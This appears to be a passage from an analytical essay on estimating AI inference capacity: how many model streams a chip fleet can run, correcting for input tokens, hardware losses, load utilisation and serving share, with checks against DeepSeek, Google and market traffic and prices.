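Before using a benchmark, a forecaster has to check that its model, precision, input and output lengths, speed per stream and number of chips match the deployment being forecast. Speed is the easiest to overlook. The GB200's throughput falls by a factor of almost six as the speed of each stream rises from 64 to 103 tokens per second. SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for Kimi K2.6* compares chips at 50 tokens per second per user for this reason. It reports 5,601 tokens per second per chip for the GB300, about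 half the figure in the table, although slower streams should permit higher throughput. The two results presumably come from different workloads or settings, so a forecast should not combine them.

SemiAnalysis warns that when prefill and decode run on separate machines, it divides some figures by the number of prefill chips or decode chips alone, so a direct cost comparison with ordinary servers isn't valid.

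Manufacturers can also choose the point on the curve where their product looks best. *NVIDIA touts GB300 to slash AI agent inference costs* (Bacudo, 2026) reports NVIDIA's claim, based on InferenceX data, that GB300 racks deliver up to 50 times the throughput per megawatt of the H100's generation. A GB300 has about 2.4 times the H100's memory bandwidth and 7.5 times its peak arithmetic, even when the GB300 is measured at 4 bits and the H100 at 8. The rest must come from software, faster links and the choice of test conditions, so it would be a mistake to apply a factor of 50 to a whole fleet.

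### Software gains on the same chip

MLPerf Inference is an older benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons. Companies submit their own results on fixed tasks. The latest round, version 6.0, dates from April 2026. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* cautions that results from different manufacturers are only partly comparable because they use different systems, models and scenarios.

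The benchmark still shows how much throughput depends on the required speed. For DeepSeek R1, NVIDIA lists 2.49 million tokens per second in the *offline* test, where all requests are available from the start. Throughput falls to 1.56 million in the *server* test, where requests arrive over time and delay is limited, and to 250,000 in the stricter *interactive* test.

The offline test used 288 chips in four GB300 racks, and each chip produced about 8,700 tokens per second. The other results may come from systems of different sizes. In the interactive test, each chip produced 870 tokens per second if the test also used 288 chips, or 3,480 if it used one rack. Without the chip count, the drop in throughput per chip from offline to interactive use could be a factor of 10 or 2.5.

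Software changes can raise throughput on the same hardware. NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* reports that software alone raised the throughput of a GB300 rack by up to 2.7 times between the version 5.1 and version 6.0 rounds, about half a year apart. This figure is NVIDIA's own and describes its best case. Sisodia reports that the vLLM project measured up to 1.7 times the throughput after replacing the program's original core.

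Software can matter more than a chip upgrade. Red Hat reports that the B200 system it submitted, which ran vLLM, beat the best system with the newer B300 by 50 percent in the server test on one model. Red Hat has an interest in this comparison too, but MLCommons publishes the underlying results.

Benchmark figures therefore go out of date quickly, and a forecaster should record the test date and software version. However, a forecaster shouldn't project 2.7-fold gains every half year on the same chips. Two more such gains would take the measured GB200 rack from 72,000 to about 525,000 output tokens per second. A third would take it past the ideal limit of 667,000, which software can't exceed for the same model and workload.

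## Allow for idle hardware and uneven demand

A throughput benchmark keeps requests queued, so the batch is always full. Customer demand varies, and a company that wants to answer quickly needs enough chips for its busiest hour. At other times, some of those chips are mostly idle. Load utilisation measures the share of benchmark throughput that a service delivers.

Idle time lowers the average number of streams running, but not the number the fleet could run if there were enough work. A forecaster therefore needs to correct for idle time when estimating the average, but not when estimating the maximum.

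### Peaks, bursts and spare capacity

Demand for chatbots and coding agents rises during working hours, falls at night and jumps from one minute to the next. *Aegaeon* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) plots ten minutes of requests for one popular model on an Alibaba cluster of more than 2,000 GPUs. Some bursts exceed the capacity that Alibaba had reserved for the model.

Companies also keep capacity in reserve for failures. If a company serves its customers from three equal regions and wants to keep serving all of them if any one region fails, each region can be at most two thirds full at the peak. With ten regions, each can be up to 90 percent full. If average demand is 80 percent of peak demand, the company with three regions has an average load utilisation of at most 53 percent, even if it predicts demand perfectly.

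Regions in different time zones can share load, because one is quiet while another is busy. But a request sent to a distant region may lose most of its stored context, so moving a long agent session can use more compute for prefill than it recovers from idle hardware.

### One large pool or many small ones

Random variation in demand matters much more for a small group of servers than for a large one. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 stream slots, each answer takes 30 seconds on average, and the company wants requests to wait one second on average before they start. The standard queueing formula gives

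average wait = chance of having to wait × average answer time ÷ (slots − average slots in use)

The Erlang C formula gives the chance that a request has to wait, assuming that requests arrive independently and answer times follow an exponential distribution. The table shows how full the fleet can be if the company divides it into pools that can't share requests.

| How the company divides 1,000 slots | Average slots in use | Load utilisation |
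|---|---|---|
| 100 pools of 10 | 620 | 62% |
| 10 pools of 100 | 915 | 91% |
| One pool of 1,000 | 985 | 98% |

In a pool of ten with 6.2 slots in use, about 12 percent of requests have to wait, for about eight seconds on average. In the single large pool, about half of all requests have to wait, but only for two seconds on average, because one of the 1,000 slots becomes free about every 30 milliseconds. Averaged over all requests, the wait is the same in both cases, yet the large pool does nearly 60 percent more work per slot.

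The example overstates the benefit of large pools because it leaves out the daily cycle in demand. Pooling evens out random differences between customers, but not peaks when all of them are busy at once. The example also has every slot running at the same speed however many are in use, whereas a real server processes each request faster when its batch is small.

Random variation in demand hardly matters for a popular model on a large fleet. On a GB200 rack running 11,400 streams of Kimi K2.6, as in Epoch AI's corrected estimate, the load would fluctuate randomly by only about 1 percent, because random fluctuations grow only with the square root of the number of streams. Nearly all the idle capacity in such a fleet comes from the daily cycle and the reserve for failures. Random variation matters more for a company that serves hundreds of less popular models.

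### Alibaba's rarely used models

Alibaba's cloud marketplace is an extreme case of divided demand. Xiang and colleagues report that 94.1 percent of its 779 models received only 1.35 percent of the requests but took up 17.7 percent of about 30,000 GPUs. Each GPU serving these models handled fewer than 0.2 requests per second, while a GPU serving one busy model can typically handle several.

The obvious remedy is to let models take turns on the same GPU. Most earlier systems switched models only after finishing a request, and Xiang and colleagues show why this saves so little. If M models each receive λ requests per second at random, and a request takes T seconds, the average number of models with at least one request in progress is

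active models = M × (1 − e^(−λT))

In one example, each of 100 models receives a request about every 27 seconds and takes 17 seconds to answer it. About 46 models are then active at any moment, although all 100 together receive only 3.7 requests per second. If each GPU can switch models only between requests, the system needs about 46 GPUs for a load that one or two could handle if every request used the same model.

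The Aegaeon system can interrupt one model partway through an answer, run another for a while and then return to the first. Switching models could otherwise take tens of seconds, but Aegaeon cuts the overhead by 97 percent by reusing parts of the serving software and preparing the next model's weights in advance. Each GPU can then serve up to seven models. In a trial deployment on a model marketplace, Aegaeon reduced the number of GPUs needed for several dozen models from 1,192 to 213.

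That 82 percent saving applies to GPUs that serve rarely used models, not to a whole fleet. If Alibaba achieved it on all of them, it would free about 4,400 of the 30,000 GPUs, or 15 percent. The models in the trial were also small, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, so their weights load much faster than the 500 GB of Kimi K2.6. A leading AI company that sends most of its traffic to a few models would gain less from this kind of pooling.

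### What low load does to cost

Patil's test of Llama 3.1 8B is part of a larger study of the cost of low load, which also covers two mixture-of-experts models, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral 8x7B. Each model ran at 16-bit and 8-bit precision on one or two H100s, at seven request rates from 1 to 200 per second, for a total of 42 runs.

The cost ranged from $0.21 per million output tokens, for Qwen at 8 bits with a full queue, to $15.25, for Mixtral at 16 bits on two chips with one request per second. Part of that range comes from comparing different models. For a single model at a single precision, the cost at one request per second was 17.5 to 36.3 times the cost at full load. The next table shows how the cost changed between those two loads for Llama at 16 bits.

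| Requests per second | Load utilisation | Cost per million output tokens | Wait for the first token, 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | $7.60 | 0.05 s |
| 5 | 20% | $1.54 | 0.71 s |
| 10 | 39% | $0.79 | 0.08 s |
| 25 | 85% | $0.37 | 0.26 s |
| 50 | 98% | $0.32 | 0.99 s |
| 100 | 100% | $0.31 | 5.0 s |
| 200 | 100% | $0.31 | 7.4 s |

(Patil attributes the long wait at five requests per second to a few outliers in a single run.)

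These multiples don't measure how idle real fleets are, because they depend on the lowest request rate Patil chose to test. If that rate had been one request every ten seconds, Llama's multiple would have been about 240 instead of 24. Patil notes that an operator who cares about cost wouldn't keep a dedicated chip for so little traffic. When Patil repeated the tests on A100s, the multiples fell to between 7.0 and 11.4, mainly because a slower chip is closer to full at the same request rate.

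The load that a server can carry without making its users wait is more useful to forecasters. Patil sets two limits for 99 percent of requests: 0.3 seconds until the first token, and an average of 50 milliseconds for each token after that. At the highest request rates that met both limits, the six combinations of model and precision cost 1.13 to 1.91 times their minimum, equivalent to a load utilisation of 52 to 88 percent.

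Even these figures may be too favourable. Llama met the limits at 25 requests per second, but at 256 output tokens per request, that rate requires 6,400 tokens per second, slightly more than the chip's measured maximum. The test had only 500 requests and lasted less than half a minute. In a longer test at the same rate, a queue would probably have built up, so the sustainable load is between 10 and 25 requests per second.

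Patil also tested irregular arrivals with one of the models. Doubling the variability of the gaps between requests changed the cost by less than 1 percent, but the average rate stayed the same throughout each two-minute test, so the tests did not measure the effect of demand changing between noon and midnight. The study is also limited by its small models, its random-token prompts and its use of servers with one or two chips, far fewer than in a commercial fleet.

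### One day at DeepSeek

The best public evidence on a large service comes from DeepSeek, which published figures for 24 hours of serving its V3 and R1 models in late February 2025. According to Wenxuecity (2025), a Chinese-language news site, the service used 226.75 servers on average and 278 at its peak, each with eight H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with slower links between chips. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025) reports 608 billion input tokens, of which 342 billion came from a cache, and 168 billion output tokens, at an average speed per stream of 20 to 22 tokens per second.

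The service produced 1.94 million output tokens per second on average. At 21 tokens per second per stream, about 93,000 streams were running at once on 1,814 chips, or 51 per chip.

The simple estimate would have given a much higher number. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) puts V3's active parameters at 37 billion, so each token takes 74 billion operations. Assuming the H800 has the same 8-bit peak as the H100, the FLOP bound is about 1,270 streams per chip, 25 times the actual average.

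This factor of 25 has two parts. The chips processed 266 billion new input tokens as well as the 168 billion output tokens, which multiplies the arithmetic by 2.6. The total was about 3.2 × 10²² operations for the day, while the chips could have performed 3.1 × 10²³ at their peak. Arithmetic utilisation was therefore about 10 percent, which accounts for the remaining factor of about 10. True utilisation was somewhat higher because this calculation leaves out attention.

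Dean also assumes 10 percent utilisation for serving customers in the AI 2027 forecast. He supposes that OpenAI used an average of 75,000 H100s for this in 2024, which he says gives about 2 trillion tokens per day. He checks the result against a public statement about the company's output by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Dean's percentage matches DeepSeek's less closely than it appears to, because he states the H100's peak at 16 bits, and by that measure DeepSeek reached about 20 percent.

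Whichever peak we use, a utilisation calculated from a whole day's or year's tokens already reflects the losses from quiet hours, half-empty batches and slow memory. A forecaster who starts from a utilisation of 10 percent calculated this way and then multiplies by a load utilisation of 60 percent counts the idle time twice. Multiplying the number of tokens a company reports serving by a load utilisation makes the same mistake.

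### How full were DeepSeek's servers?

DeepSeek's average of 226.75 servers is 82 percent of its peak of 278. This ratio is not the load utilisation, because it does not measure how busy each server was.

DeepSeek's *open infra index* also gives a throughput per server of 73,700 input tokens and 14,800 output tokens per second. At these rates, the day's input would occupy about 95 servers and its output about 131, for a total of about 227, which is almost exactly the average number in use. So the two rates must describe separate groups of servers, one for prefill and one for decode, and they must be averages over the day rather than peak rates. Multiplying 14,800 by all 227 servers would overestimate the output by a factor of 1.7.

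To estimate how full the servers were, we need to know how much similar hardware can process with a full queue. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports a test on 96 H100s, with prefill and decode on separate servers and inputs of 2,000 tokens.

| Tokens per second, per server | LMSYS benchmark | DeepSeek's daily average | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
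| New input tokens | 52,300 | 32,200 | 62% |
| Output tokens | 22,300 | 14,800 | 66% |

The figure of 32,200 leaves out the input that DeepSeek took from its cache. Both ratios are close to two thirds, which would be a plausible load utilisation for the servers in use. But DeepSeek's chips had slower links, its customers' texts had many different lengths, and its software may have been better than LMSYS's. The comparison makes a load utilisation of 10 percent very unlikely, but it is too rough to distinguish 50 percent from 80 percent.

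The LMSYS test also shows how a benchmark can understate the cost of serving. LMSYS puts the cost at $0.20 per million output tokens, which is what the decode servers alone would cost at $2 per chip-hour. At the same rent, DeepSeek's whole service cost $87,072 for the day, or $0.52 per million output tokens, because that total also includes prefill and servers that were not full.

### Google's idle machines

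Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, measured the energy Google uses for a median text prompt to its Gemini assistant. They attributed 0.02 of the 0.24 watt-hours to idle machines, or about 10 percent using unrounded figures. They included this energy because Google keeps machines ready for traffic spikes and failures, and because machines sometimes stand idle while switching jobs.

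Machines were probably idle more than 10 percent of the time, since an idle machine draws less power than a busy one. Excluding cooling and other overheads, the active machines used about 0.20 watt-hours. Machines were idle about 17 percent of the time if an idle machine draws half as much power as an active one, and about 23 percent if it draws a third as much.

This sets an upper limit on load utilisation of roughly 80 percent but no lower limit, because the study counts a machine as active even when it runs a batch at a quarter of its full size. The results for DeepSeek and Google are compatible, and both suggest that a large service with one main model is full for well over half of the hours it pays for. The evidence is thin, though, because it consists of one day of data from one company and an energy figure for one product from the other.

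### The part of the fleet that serves

A forecaster has to know how many chips serve users before applying any of these percentages, because some chips that have been sold are not yet switched on. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold AI chips equal to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were running by then if installation takes three months, and about 12 million if it takes six. The running example uses the 27,000 GB200 racks sold by that date. At the same ratios, between 16,000 and 22,000 of them were running, and perhaps fewer, because the newest chips make up a larger share of recent sales.

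A company uses some of its operating chips for training and experiments. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) finds that OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and serving in 2025, after using a larger share for research in 2024. At the end of 2025 OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, so about 870,000 were serving if the even split still held. Epoch AI gives totals for four other developers but does not divide them between research and serving.

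These totals leave out chips on which Microsoft and other cloud companies run OpenAI's models for their own customers. Epoch AI thinks these might add about 25 percent to OpenAI's compute. Because all of them are used for serving, they would raise the number of chips running OpenAI's models by half, from 870,000 to about 1.3 million. Google's total is more likely to be too high. Epoch AI's best guess is that slightly under half of Google's AI chips are used by Google DeepMind and for its models. The rest go to cloud customers and to uses such as recommendation systems.

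Dean's forecast divides a leading company's compute more finely.

| Use of compute | 2025 | 2026 | Last quarter of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Generating training data | 20% | 20% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 5% | 6% | 35% |
| AI agents doing research | 3% | 4% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 30% | 28% | 13% |
| Monitoring other AI systems | 2% | 2% | 4% |

Dean forecast 30 percent for customers in 2025, well below the half that Epoch AI later estimated for OpenAI. He calls this part of his forecast a best guess, and he made it before the year ended.

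The share of compute in the table that goes to "running the model" depends on which uses are counted. Agents, customers and monitoring together take 34 percent of compute in 2026. Adding the models that generate training data brings the total to 54 percent, and much of the post-training within "training runs" also consists of generating text. A count of all streams should include this generation for training, but a count of AI workers should probably leave it out, because a model that writes practice answers for its successor is not doing work a company would otherwise hire a person to do.

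### Attempts to level demand

Companies have good reason to move work from busy hours to quiet ones. DeepSeek charged less at night, and the American companies' batch discounts partly serve the same purpose. A company can also lower each subscriber's token quota at busy times. A discount moves requests to another hour, so the day's total stays about the same or rises. But a quota may make some customers give up, in which case the number of tokens served understates demand.

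Levelling demand over the day can recover only the capacity that the daily cycle leaves idle. If DeepSeek had kept all 278 servers as busy all day as its average server was, it would have served 23 percent more tokens. This gain is useful but small compared with the other corrections to a count of AI copies.

Better planning can achieve some of the same gain. *SageServe* (2025) describes a system that forecasts traffic in each region, adjusts the number of replicas in advance, and leaves room for non-urgent work. On a week of real traffic with more than 10 million requests, it reduced the GPU-hours needed by 25 percent. Serving the same traffic with a quarter fewer GPU-hours raises a fleet's load utilisation by a third, for example from 45 to 60 percent.

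Demand may also grow until there are few quiet hours. Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold per year and the capacity to produce them about 3.4-fold. Both estimates are rough, and rising prices would hold back demand, but a low load utilisation measured in 2025 would be a poor guide to a year when customers compete for scarce chips.

### Capacity and average use

Consider a company whose chips could run 1 million streams at full load. It assigns half of them to serving, and these have an average load utilisation of 60 percent. Three different counts are all correct:

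| Question | Streams |
|---|---|
| How many streams are serving users on average? | 300,000 |
| How many could the serving chips run? | 500,000 |
| How many could the company run if it stopped all training and experiments? | 1,000,000 |

The first count works for estimating how much work AI does for customers today, or what a token costs, since somebody has to pay for the idle hours. The second and third work for estimating what a company could do if it had a reason to run as many copies as possible. Most of the forecasts that started this discussion, including Karnofsky's and Davidson's, are about the third. Multiplying those forecasts by a chatbot service's load utilisation would be wrong, because low demand at night doesn't limit what the chips can do.

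A company with a large backlog of internal work can move from the first count towards the second without taking capacity from its customers. Suppose its average customer demand is 82 percent of the peak, as at DeepSeek. Customers then use about 370,000 streams at the busiest hour, leaving 130,000 for the company's own agents, and more at night. Over the day, the agents could use 200,000 streams on average.

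According to DeepSeek's own account, reproduced in Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*, the company used all its servers for customers at the daytime peak and moved some to research and training at night. *ROSE* (2026) proposes mixing the work more finely, by having GPUs that serve customers also generate the practice attempts that agents need for reinforcement learning.

Using idle chips for internal work has practical limits. Some of the spare capacity is a reserve for failures, so internal work has to stop within seconds when customers need the chips. An agent that stops may lose its KV cache and have to process a long context again. Work that can run only at night also takes longer. An agent that needs 24 hours of running time and gets eight hours a day takes three days to finish, which matters if the next experiment depends on the result. Internal agents that use the same model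 as customers avoid some of these problems because they can join batches that have room.

Dean's forecast applies the 10 percent utilisation to customers, but calculates the number of research agents from the chips' memory and bandwidth, as if these chips were always busy. He doesn't discuss this difference. Assuming constant use is reasonable for a company with more research ideas than chips, but would be much less reasonable for one whose agents spend most of the day waiting for people to read their results and decide what to try next.

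## Assemble the corrected estimate and project it

The corrections fit into one formula, which replaces the division of peak operations by the operations one copy needs:

active streams = chips × serving share × throughput per chip ÷ stream speed

Throughput is output tokens per second at full load, for the model, context length and stream speed in the forecast. It can fall as streams get faster, so each speed needs its own throughput figure. On a GB200 rack running Kimi K2.6, with Epoch AI's corrections for real hardware, tripling the speed from 35 to 107 tokens per second cuts the number of streams almost twelvefold. In his post on Cotra and Piper's blog, Davidson assumes that the number of AIs falls only in proportion to speed, so 10 million AIs at human speed could instead be 1 million at ten times that speed or 100,000 at a hundred times.

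Two more formulas convert the result into other counts:

open sessions = active streams ÷ duty cycle

average streams in use = active streams × load utilisation

The number of open sessions also can't exceed the number of KV caches the operator can store. Only the estimate of the average should include load utilisation.

### From 321,000 streams per rack to 11,400

The table applies the corrections to one GB200 rack that serves Kimi K2.6 with the standard request of 8,000 input and 1,000 output tokens.

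| What the estimate includes | Output tokens per second | Streams at 35 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP bound: output tokens at the 4-bit peak | 11.25 million | 321,000 |
| Input tokens as well | 1.25 million | 36,000 |
| Attention as well (Epoch AI's ideal formula) | 667,000 | 19,000 |
| Losses on real hardware (Epoch AI's corrected estimate) | 400,000 | 11,400 |
| Best results in public tests | 72,000 to 100,000 | 2,000 to 2,900 |
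| One-copy bound | 910 | 26 |

The largest correction is to include the input, which requires no knowledge of hardware. A forecaster who makes only this correction removes most of the overestimate.

The corrected estimate of 11,400 streams is 28 times below the FLOP bound and about 440 times above the one-copy bound. But it is extrapolated from tests on smaller systems, and the public tests support only 2,000 to 2,900 streams. Those tests probably understate how many streams a rack could run at 35 tokens per second, because their Kimi K2.6 streams ran faster than that. A careful forecaster would use the full range of 2,000 to 11,400.

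The geometric mean of the two bounds, about 2,900, is close to Epoch AI's corrected estimate only by coincidence. With 128,000 input tokens per request, the bounds stay the same but the corrected estimate drops to about 300 streams per rack.

### From one rack to the fleet

If all 48,000 GB200 and GB300 racks sold by the end of 2025 were installed and serving, they could run 570 million streams with the standard request or 14 million with 128,000 input tokens, as estimated earlier. The next table shows the counts if 70 percent of the racks are running, half of those serve users, and the racks serving users have a load utilisation of 60 percent. The last column uses the earlier estimate for servers that take 90 percent of the input from stored caches.

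| Streams, in millions | 8,000 input tokens | 128,000, no reuse | 128,000, 90% reused |
|---|---|---|---|
| All racks sold | 570 | 14 | 57 |
| Racks installed | 400 | 10 | 40 |
| Racks that serve users | 200 | 5 | 20 |
| Average in use | 120 | 3 | 12 |

All these figures use Epoch AI's corrected throughput. At the throughput of the public tests, the 120 million in the last row would be 22 to 30 million.

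At a duty cycle of 30 percent, the 200 million streams on the serving racks support about 670 million open sessions. That is 38,000 sessions per GB200 rack, which just fits in memory because each rack has room for about 43,000 caches of this length.

For agents with long contexts, memory limits the number of sessions. With 90 percent reuse, each GB200 rack could run about 1,200 streams, enough for 4,000 sessions at a duty cycle of 30 percent, but its memory holds only 2,900 caches of 128,000 tokens. If the operator keeps all caches in that memory, the 2,900 sessions occupy only 870 streams, and some of the rack's computing capacity goes unused.

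### Davidson's 300,000 copies of GPT-4

To redo Davidson's estimate for serving, we start from the peak throughput of GPT-4's training chips, about 7.5 × 10¹⁸ operations per second if they trained at 40 percent utilisation. We then multiply by a typical serving utilisation and divide by the trillion operations that Davidson assumes GPT-4 needs per token.

Epoch AI based its range of 5 to 30 percent for serving utilisation partly on its own estimates for Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek's published day of traffic falls inside that range, at about 10 percent of the chips' 8-bit peak. If the servers were about two thirds full, utilisation would have been 15 percent at full load. The full-load figure is the right one to compare because Davidson asks what the chips could run.

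The answer also depends on which tokens we count. In Davidson's post, each copy is "processing" ten tokens per second, which could include the tokens it reads, but in his podcast interview the copies are "producing" text. The table shows both interpretations. DeepSeek's chips processed about 1.6 new input tokens for each output token.

| Utilisation | Ten tokens per second, read or written | Ten written, with DeepSeek's mix of input | Ten written, with eight input tokens each |
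|---|---|---|---|
| 40%, as in training | 300,000 | 116,000 | 33,000 |
| 30% | 225,000 | 87,000 | 25,000 |
| 15% | 113,000 | 44,000 | 12,500 |
| 5% | 38,000 | 15,000 | 4,200 |

About 44,000 copies is a reasonable replacement for the 300,000 if each copy writes ten tokens per second. The 15 percent only roughly applies, though, because DeepSeek ran a different model design on newer chips.

Davidson's post recognises that the memory could not hold 300,000 sets of weights, and that each set can serve many tasks at once. If the chips were A100s with 80 GB of memory, there were about 24,000 of them, and they could hold roughly 1,900 sets of weights for a 500-billion-parameter model at 16 bits. The corrected count is therefore still more than 20 times the limit that would apply if each instance needed its own set.

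The size of the model is uncertain too. The web page *GPT-4* repeats an unconfirmed leak that the model has 1.8 trillion parameters, uses about 280 billion of them for each token and was trained on 13 trillion tokens. With those figures, Davidson's own method would give about 390,000 copies instead of 300,000, a much smaller change than the correction for serving makes.

### Count each loss once

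The easiest mistake to make when correcting an estimate is to count the same loss twice. Every published figure already includes some of the losses, so a forecaster has to know which ones before multiplying by further correction factors.

| Starting figure | Losses it already contains | What to apply next |
|---|---|---|
| Chip's stated peak | None | Input tokens, serving utilisation, serving share |
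| Epoch AI's ideal throughput | Input, attention and the reading of weights and caches | Losses on real hardware, serving share |
| Benchmark throughput at full load | All hardware and software losses in the test | Serving share |
| Utilisation from a company's daily tokens | The same losses, plus idle hours and part-empty batches | Serving share; divide by load utilisation to get capacity |
| Tokens a company reports serving | Everything, including the serving share | Divide by load utilisation to get its serving capacity |

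For an average instead of a maximum, the first three rows also need load utilisation. The last two don't.

Suppose someone starts from the 72,000 output tokens per second that testers measured on a rack, remembers that language models reach only about 10 percent of a chip's peak, and reduces the figure to 7,200. The measurement already includes that loss, so the result is ten times too low. Colleagues may not question it because it looks cautious.

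A utilisation figure is usable only if we know the precision of the peak it refers to. The public tests imply that Kimi K2.6 and its predecessor used 6 to 8 percent of the rack's 4-bit peak, which is equivalent to 12 to 16 percent of its 8-bit peak, if we count only multiplication by the weights. A forecaster who multiplies the 8-bit percentage by the 4-bit peak doubles the instance count. Epoch AI's range of 5 to 30 percent refers to the 4-bit peak on chips that support it and to the 8-bit peak on others, so the peak to multiply it by depends on the chip.

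By the same calculation, Epoch AI's corrected throughput of 400,000 tokens per second uses 32 percent of the rack's 4-bit peak. That is slightly above the range Epoch AI had assumed seven months earlier, while the public tests are near the bottom of that range. This is another reason to treat 11,400 streams per rack as optimistic.

Using total instead of active parameters makes the count 31 times too low for Kimi K2.6 and about six times too low for GPT-4, based on its leaked dimensions. The leak also mistakenly gives the arithmetic for one token as 560 "TFLOPs", or trillions of operations, when two operations for each of 280 billion parameters come to 560 billion. Using the leaked figure would imply that GPT-4's training chips could run only about 390 copies of the model.

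Counting input tokens as output tokens is harder to notice, because many companies report a single total for both. For the standard request, this mistake makes the count nine times too high.

### Combine the ranges on a logarithmic scale

Most of the inputs are uncertain by a factor rather than a fixed amount, so it makes sense to combine them as factors and use the geometric mean as the midpoint of a wide range. For Epoch AI's range of 500 million to 20 billion output tokens per second, the geometric mean is 3.2 billion, while an ordinary average is about 10 billion.

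If the inputs are independent and each has a 90 percent range, the range of their product follows approximately from

(log of the combined ratio)² = sum of (log of each input's ratio)²

where an input's ratio is the top of its range divided by the bottom. The rule is exact if each input has a log-normal distribution, meaning that its logarithm follows the usual bell curve.

As an example, we estimate how many streams the 48,000 racks could run for users at 35 tokens per second when we don't know how long the requests are. The ranges are judgements based on the evidence for each input.

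| Input | Low | High | High ÷ low | Share of the total squared log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racks sold that are running | 60% | 80% | 1.3 | under 1% |
| Serving share | 35% | 70% | 2 | 3% |
| Output tokens per second per rack, standard request | 72,000 | 400,000 | 5.6 | 17% |
| Reduction for longer context | 40-fold | none | 40 | 80% |

The central estimate is about 13 million streams, with a range from 1.6 million to 100 million, a factor of 63. Multiplying all the low values together, and then all the high ones, would have given a factor of almost 600, because that assumes every input is at its worst or its best at the same time.

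Context length accounts for four fifths of the uncertainty. If the forecaster knows that the requests have 8,000 input tokens, the estimate becomes 80 million, with a range of 31 to 200 million. An hour spent finding out how long the requests are, and how much of each request the servers can reuse, therefore improves the estimate more than a week spent refining the number of installed racks. Stream speed isn't in the table because the forecaster chooses it.

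The rule fails when the inputs are correlated. If services with long contexts also tended to have poorly tuned software, the ratio could rise from 63 to as much as 230. A wide range also pulls the mean well above the midpoint, here to about 28 million streams. The mean is the right figure for calculations that need an expected value, such as revenue.

With more inputs, it is easier to have a computer draw thousands of random values for each, multiply them, and look at the spread of the results. Epoch AI did this for the total memory bandwidth of the world's AI chips, drawing each quarter's shipments from a log-normal distribution. It also gave more weight to samples that agreed with six known facts, such as NVIDIA's statement that it had sold 4 million chips of the H100's generation outside China by October 2025. A forecaster can similarly discard any sample in which the world's chips could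 not have handled the observed traffic.

Two estimates of the same quantity can be combined by drawing samples from each, as Epoch AI did with its two estimates of OpenAI's daily tokens. The spread of the combined estimate then reflects the disagreement between the methods.

### Check the result against traffic and prices

In his *I/O 2026* speech, Google's chief executive said that Google was processing more than 3.2 quadrillion tokens per month in May, or 1.2 billion per second (Pichai 2026). Epoch AI thinks this very likely includes input tokens. If we guess that there are eight input tokens per output token, Google would be generating about 130 million tokens per second, which is 3.9 million streams at 35 tokens per second. If Google's requests had the same mix as DeepSeek's, with 3.6 input tokens per output token before any reuse, the output would be 260 million tokens per second.

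Epoch AI cites an estimate by the newsletter Exponential View that the whole world processes 40 quadrillion tokens per quarter, or about 5 billion per second. At eight input tokens per output token, that is 560 million output tokens per second, or 16 million streams.

These figures set a minimum for capacity, since the world's chips already handle this much traffic. That minimum is too high for the one-copy bound to be a good estimate of capacity. With one copy of Kimi K2.6 per stream, all 48,000 racks together would generate only about 55 million tokens per second, a tenth of the traffic. Other chips carry much of that traffic, and many of the models are smaller, but these differences would be unlikely to close the gap without batching.

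The traffic also provides a rough test of the central estimate of 13 million streams. If the GB200 and GB300 racks carried 40 percent of the traffic, in line with their share of the world's AI computing power, about 6.4 million of their streams were in use on average. At a load utilisation of 60 percent, the racks could have run 11 million. That is closer to 13 million than we should expect from such uncertain inputs. Google, for example, runs its models mostly on its own chips, and nobody outside the companies knows how large the average model is.

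Prices provide a weaker check. Epoch AI converts $300 into 25 million output tokens of Kimi K2.6, which implies that Moonshot AI collects about $12 per million output tokens, including the charge for input, on requests with 25,000 input tokens. A GB200 rack costs a large owner about $134 per hour, so at $12 per million tokens it must generate at least 3,100 tokens per second to cover its cost, enough for about 90 streams. Epoch AI's corrected estimate for such requests is about 125,000 tokens per second per rack, which would bring the rack's cost to 30 cents per million output tokens.

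The price is 40 times that cost, yet Epoch AI guesses that Moonshot sells close to cost. Both can be true only if Moonshot's own servers are far less efficient than the racks in the estimate. They may use slower or more expensive chips, run partly empty, or fall well short of the corrected throughput, but we can't tell which from the price. The price rules out very low counts but is consistent with either 2,000 or 11,400 streams.

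A price check also depends on the assumed rental price of a chip, which can change the answer severalfold. Milkweed found that $80 of tokens did about 13 hours of human work, or $6 per hour of work, which it equated to half an hour on an H100 at Amazon's cloud price. At the $2 per hour that Erdil assumes, $6 buys three hours on the chip, and Milkweed's estimate falls from 8 million worker equivalents to 1.3 million.

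### How fast serving capacity grows

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the world's AI computing power was growing 3.4-fold per year and its memory bandwidth 4.1-fold. It also estimated that the AI chips shipped since 2022 had a total bandwidth of 70 million TB/s, which it uses as a rough proxy for the capacity to serve models. Its range for bandwidth growth is 4.0-fold to 4.5-fold per year, which reflects only uncertainty about which versions of each chip customers bought.

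In the long run, growth should follow the slower of the two rates. As bandwidth grows relative to arithmetic, the critical batch size falls by about 17 percent per year and more services become limited by arithmetic. In the short run, a service that spends most of its time reading memory can grow at the faster rate. When Epoch AI modelled short and long requests separately, growth was close to 3.4-fold for both, although it had expected the faster rate to matter most for long requests, such as those in software engineering.

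Because that model leaves out reused context, it probably understates how much agents depend on memory. A newer result also suggests this. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a page updated in November 2026, reports that agentic inference capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. The capacity measure accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic.

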